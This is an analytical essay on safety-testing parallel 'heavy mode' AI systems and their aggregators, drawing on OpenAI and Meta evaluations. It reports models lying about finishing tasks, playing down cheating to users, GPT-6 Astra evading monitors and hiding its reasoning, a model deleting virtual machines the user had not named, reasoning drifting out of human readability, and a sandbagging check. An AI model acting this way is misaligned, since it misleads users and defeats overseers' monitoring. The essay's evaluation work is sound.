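In every grade, the developer can start from a model whose ordinary safety training discourages inventing cases. The table shows what heavy-mode training could add if the developer rewarded citing real cases and keeping warnings in the merged answer.

| Grade | The invented case | The lost warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nothing | Nothing (the developer has to rewrite the rule) |
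| Prompted aggregator | Nothing | Nothing (the developer can reword the prompt) |
| Aggregator-only training | The aggregator can learn to leave it out | The aggregator can learn to keep it |
| Co-training with separate rewards | Threads can learn not to invent it | The aggregator can learn to keep it |
| Joint training | Threads lose credit when it spoils the merged answer | The aggregator can learn to keep it, and threads can learn to state it where the aggregator will use it |

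If the same model writes the parallel answers and is then prompted to merge them, its ordinary honesty training may carry over to the merging step, but it has not been trained to merge answers.

The mathematics for safety is the same as for accuracy. If the developer adds a safety score $s$ for the merged answer to the reward $r$, $r+s$ replaces $r$ in the gradient. In aggregator-only training, $s$ changes only how the aggregator merges the threads. In joint training, each thread also gets credit for the average safety score of the sets that contain it. Suppose the aggregator keeps warnings at the end of a thread but loses those in the middle. Aggregator-only training can teach the aggregator to keep those too, while joint training can also teach the threads to put their warnings at the end. A separate reward for including a warning would be the same wherever the thread put it, so that reward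 alone would not teach threads where to put warnings.

### Correct answers and honest ones

None of this happens if the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct merged answer of 77 earns full marks whether or not it falsely adds that every thread agreed, so the update does not favor leaving the claim out. Mathematics problems also contain no dangerous requests to refuse. SPIRAL's reward is end to end in the strict sense, but it trains the system only to give correct answers.

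More capable models aren't reliably more honest. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute that are more relevant to merging. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol described a strategy as cheating, but it often played this down or left it out when reporting to the user. These tests didn't involve a heavy mode, but an aggregator also reports on work the user doesn't see, so it could have the same fault.

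Joint training could make threads harder for people to read, because it rewards them for their effect on the aggregator, not for being clear to a person. A thread could drift towards abbreviations or cues that only the aggregator uses. The grammar errors in messages between GPT-6 agents might be a mild case of this, though there are other possible explanations.

The drift would matter because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. The UK institute found that monitors given only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the reasoning has become less useful for monitoring with GPT-6 Astra. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows, and its reasoning includes less incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This makes any further loss of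 readability more harmful, though it isn't evidence about how OpenAI trained Pro.

Two things may limit the drift. When joint training uses a verifiable reward, a thread loses credit if its persuasive wording leads the aggregator to a wrong answer. The developer can also have the aggregator read only each thread's final reply, as LongCat's does, so that the wording of the longer reasoning can't influence the aggregator directly.

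### Choosing among threads is a form of optimisation

Best-of-*n* selection changes which answers users see without changing any weights. Imagine ranking every thread the model could write by the scorer's preference, from $u=0$ for the worst to $u=1$ for the best. A single random thread is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of $n$ threads has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

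$$D=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 threads and about 4.55 for 256. It is an upper bound because ties and identical threads make the true figure smaller.

The system can return an answer only if one of its $n$ threads contains it, so selection can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was in a single thread. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in cap, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced.

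Within that cap, a flawed scorer can still make false claims much more common. Suppose 10% of threads falsely say that something was checked, and the scorer always ranks those threads highest because they sound more certain. If the threads are independent, a false claim reaches 10% of users with one thread, 34% with four, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. If the scorer instead always ranks those threads lowest, a false claim gets through only when every thread contains it, which with four threads happens once in 10,000 questions.

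Most scorers are somewhere in between. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The top-scoring thread of 16 then scores about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but only half of that lead is real and the rest is error. If the error comes from overrating long or confident answers, users get longer and more confident answers as well as better ones.

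A safety test on single threads would find the 10% but wouldn't show whether users of the heavy mode would see 81% or almost none. Single-thread results therefore can't reliably replace tests of the heavy mode, even if the aggregator hasn't been trained.

### How OpenAI tested Pro

OpenAI judged that safety results from GPT-5's ordinary thinking model were "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, and didn't rerun those evaluations with parallel computation. It made an exception for biology because the ordinary model was close to the company's High threshold, which concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, and parallel computation could raise the scores.

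Critics objected that the strongest setting was the one without a full assessment. The criticism grew with GPT-5.4 Pro, which gentic.news said was released without its own safety documentation. The website accepted that Pro was probably software around the ordinary model, but argued that the complete system was more capable in areas relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards partly support this argument, since both warn that different scaffolding (the software around a model) could bring out behaviour beyond what the tests found.

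In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI kept the proxy argument but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5 on two of these tests. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.4 had scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and Pro scored 39.3%, so the parallel setting raised the score about five times as much as the new model did. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.67%, one question above the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 fell below it.

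The proxy therefore led to the right decision even though it mispredicted the scores. Pro's jump in biochemistry was far smaller than the 30% that OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate. OpenAI was also already applying its High safeguards to GPT-5.5 in both biology and cybersecurity, so passing one more High-level test changed nothing. It skipped a set of hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale.

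To rule out Critical, the next level and the highest in the framework, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 Sol large amounts of computation and let them pursue many parallel lines of investigation for days. That may well be a harder test than running Pro would have been. GPT-6 Astra then reached Critical in cybersecurity, so a Pro version has no further threshold to cross there. The Next Web (2026) reported at Astra's launch that paid tiers would get a Pro version.

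In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because these cover the vast majority of use. It runs capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound. Testing safety at low settings is a sensible way to estimate how often ordinary users see a bad answer, but it gives little information about how a heavy mode behaves.

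More reasoning doesn't always make behaviour safer. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. In one case, Sol deleted work on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named. Tests that use only the lowest reasoning effort, or only chat, could miss a fault like this.

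### Meta's test of the whole product

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) instead tests Contemplating mode in its production configuration, because users can't change its software settings. It uses a subset of the tests run on Muse Spark, the underlying model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 55.7 | 60.9 |
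| Practical molecular biology questions | 54.4 | 52.0 |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 95.4 |
| Refusal of chemical weapons requests | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1 | 82.5 |

The refusal figures mean that Contemplating did not refuse about 23 of the 501 biology requests, compared with about 10 for Muse Spark. The honesty test, MASK, pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states to be true. Meta still rated Contemplating's risk as "moderate or lower" with the same safeguards, and suggested that the product's system prompt could explain the drop in honesty.

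That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out the merging as a cause. Muse Spark's ordinary thinking mode inside the same Meta AI product is a better control. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, the thinking mode complied with 2.2% of 600 harmful requests, compared with 1.3% for Contemplating. At least one of 22 standard attacks worked on 8.2% of the requests in the thinking mode and 7.2% in Contemplating, a difference well within the margin of error. These results show no sign that parallel agents weakened refusals on cyber misuse. Meta gives no honesty figure for the thinking mode.

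Testing the finished product also has a drawback, because its safeguards can hide the underlying model's abilities. Contemplating refused every prompt in a social engineering test, so Meta learned nothing about its ability in that area. In a check for deliberate underperformance, threats to discontinue the model raised refusals on the human pathogen questions from 2.1% to 55.9%. Meta attributes this to safety training, because the model's reasoning treated the threats as attempted jailbreaks, but acknowledges that refusals make it hard to tell hidden ability from caution. When testing Muse Spark itself, Meta had used a version without refusal training to avoid this problem.

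Meta compared repeated independent attempts by Muse Spark at hacking challenges with a parallel setup similar to Contemplating, at budgets from $10 to $500 per challenge. Repeated attempts did better at every budget. The pass@k scoring may explain this, if it counted a challenge as solved once any attempt succeeded. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, so they don't need an aggregator to pick the right attempt. A novice with eight conflicting answers about a laboratory procedure can't check them as easily, so a good aggregator gives them help they wouldn't get by asking the ordinary model repeatedly. Results from the ordinary model are therefore a safer substitute for testing the parallel product on hacking than on biology.

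### Whether the proxy argument needs an untrained aggregator

Proxies are easiest to justify when the heavy mode is only software around a tested model. A determined user could build something similar by asking the ordinary model many times, so the developer has to make that model safe against such use anyway.

If the aggregator only selects one thread's answer, behaviour that appears in one thread in 10,000 can reach at most 16 users in 10,000 when the product runs 16 threads per user. This limit holds whether or not the developer trained the selector, provided the threads behave as they did in the test.

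An aggregator that writes its own answer can produce text that none of the threads contained, so its training matters a great deal. If it uses the same weights as the tested model and is only prompted to merge, tests with long, conflicting documents in the prompt give some idea of how it will behave. If the developer trained those weights to merge, a merging prompt can trigger behavior that ordinary tests never do. If the aggregator is a separate summary model, like LongCat's, tests of the thread model don't run the aggregator's weights at all.

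SPIRAL shows that a jointly trained model can outperform a GRPO-trained one when both use several threads, but not when they use one. A tester who looked only at single chains would have rated the two models equal. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model doesn't rule out a similar difference between single-chain and multi-thread results.

Testing the merged answers directly would avoid the problem, and for refusals it is cheap. If each prompt used 90,000 output tokens, a 501-prompt test at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices would cost about $1,350. Long hacking tests cost up to $500 for a single challenge in Meta's comparison, so cost is a better reason to rely on proxies for those.
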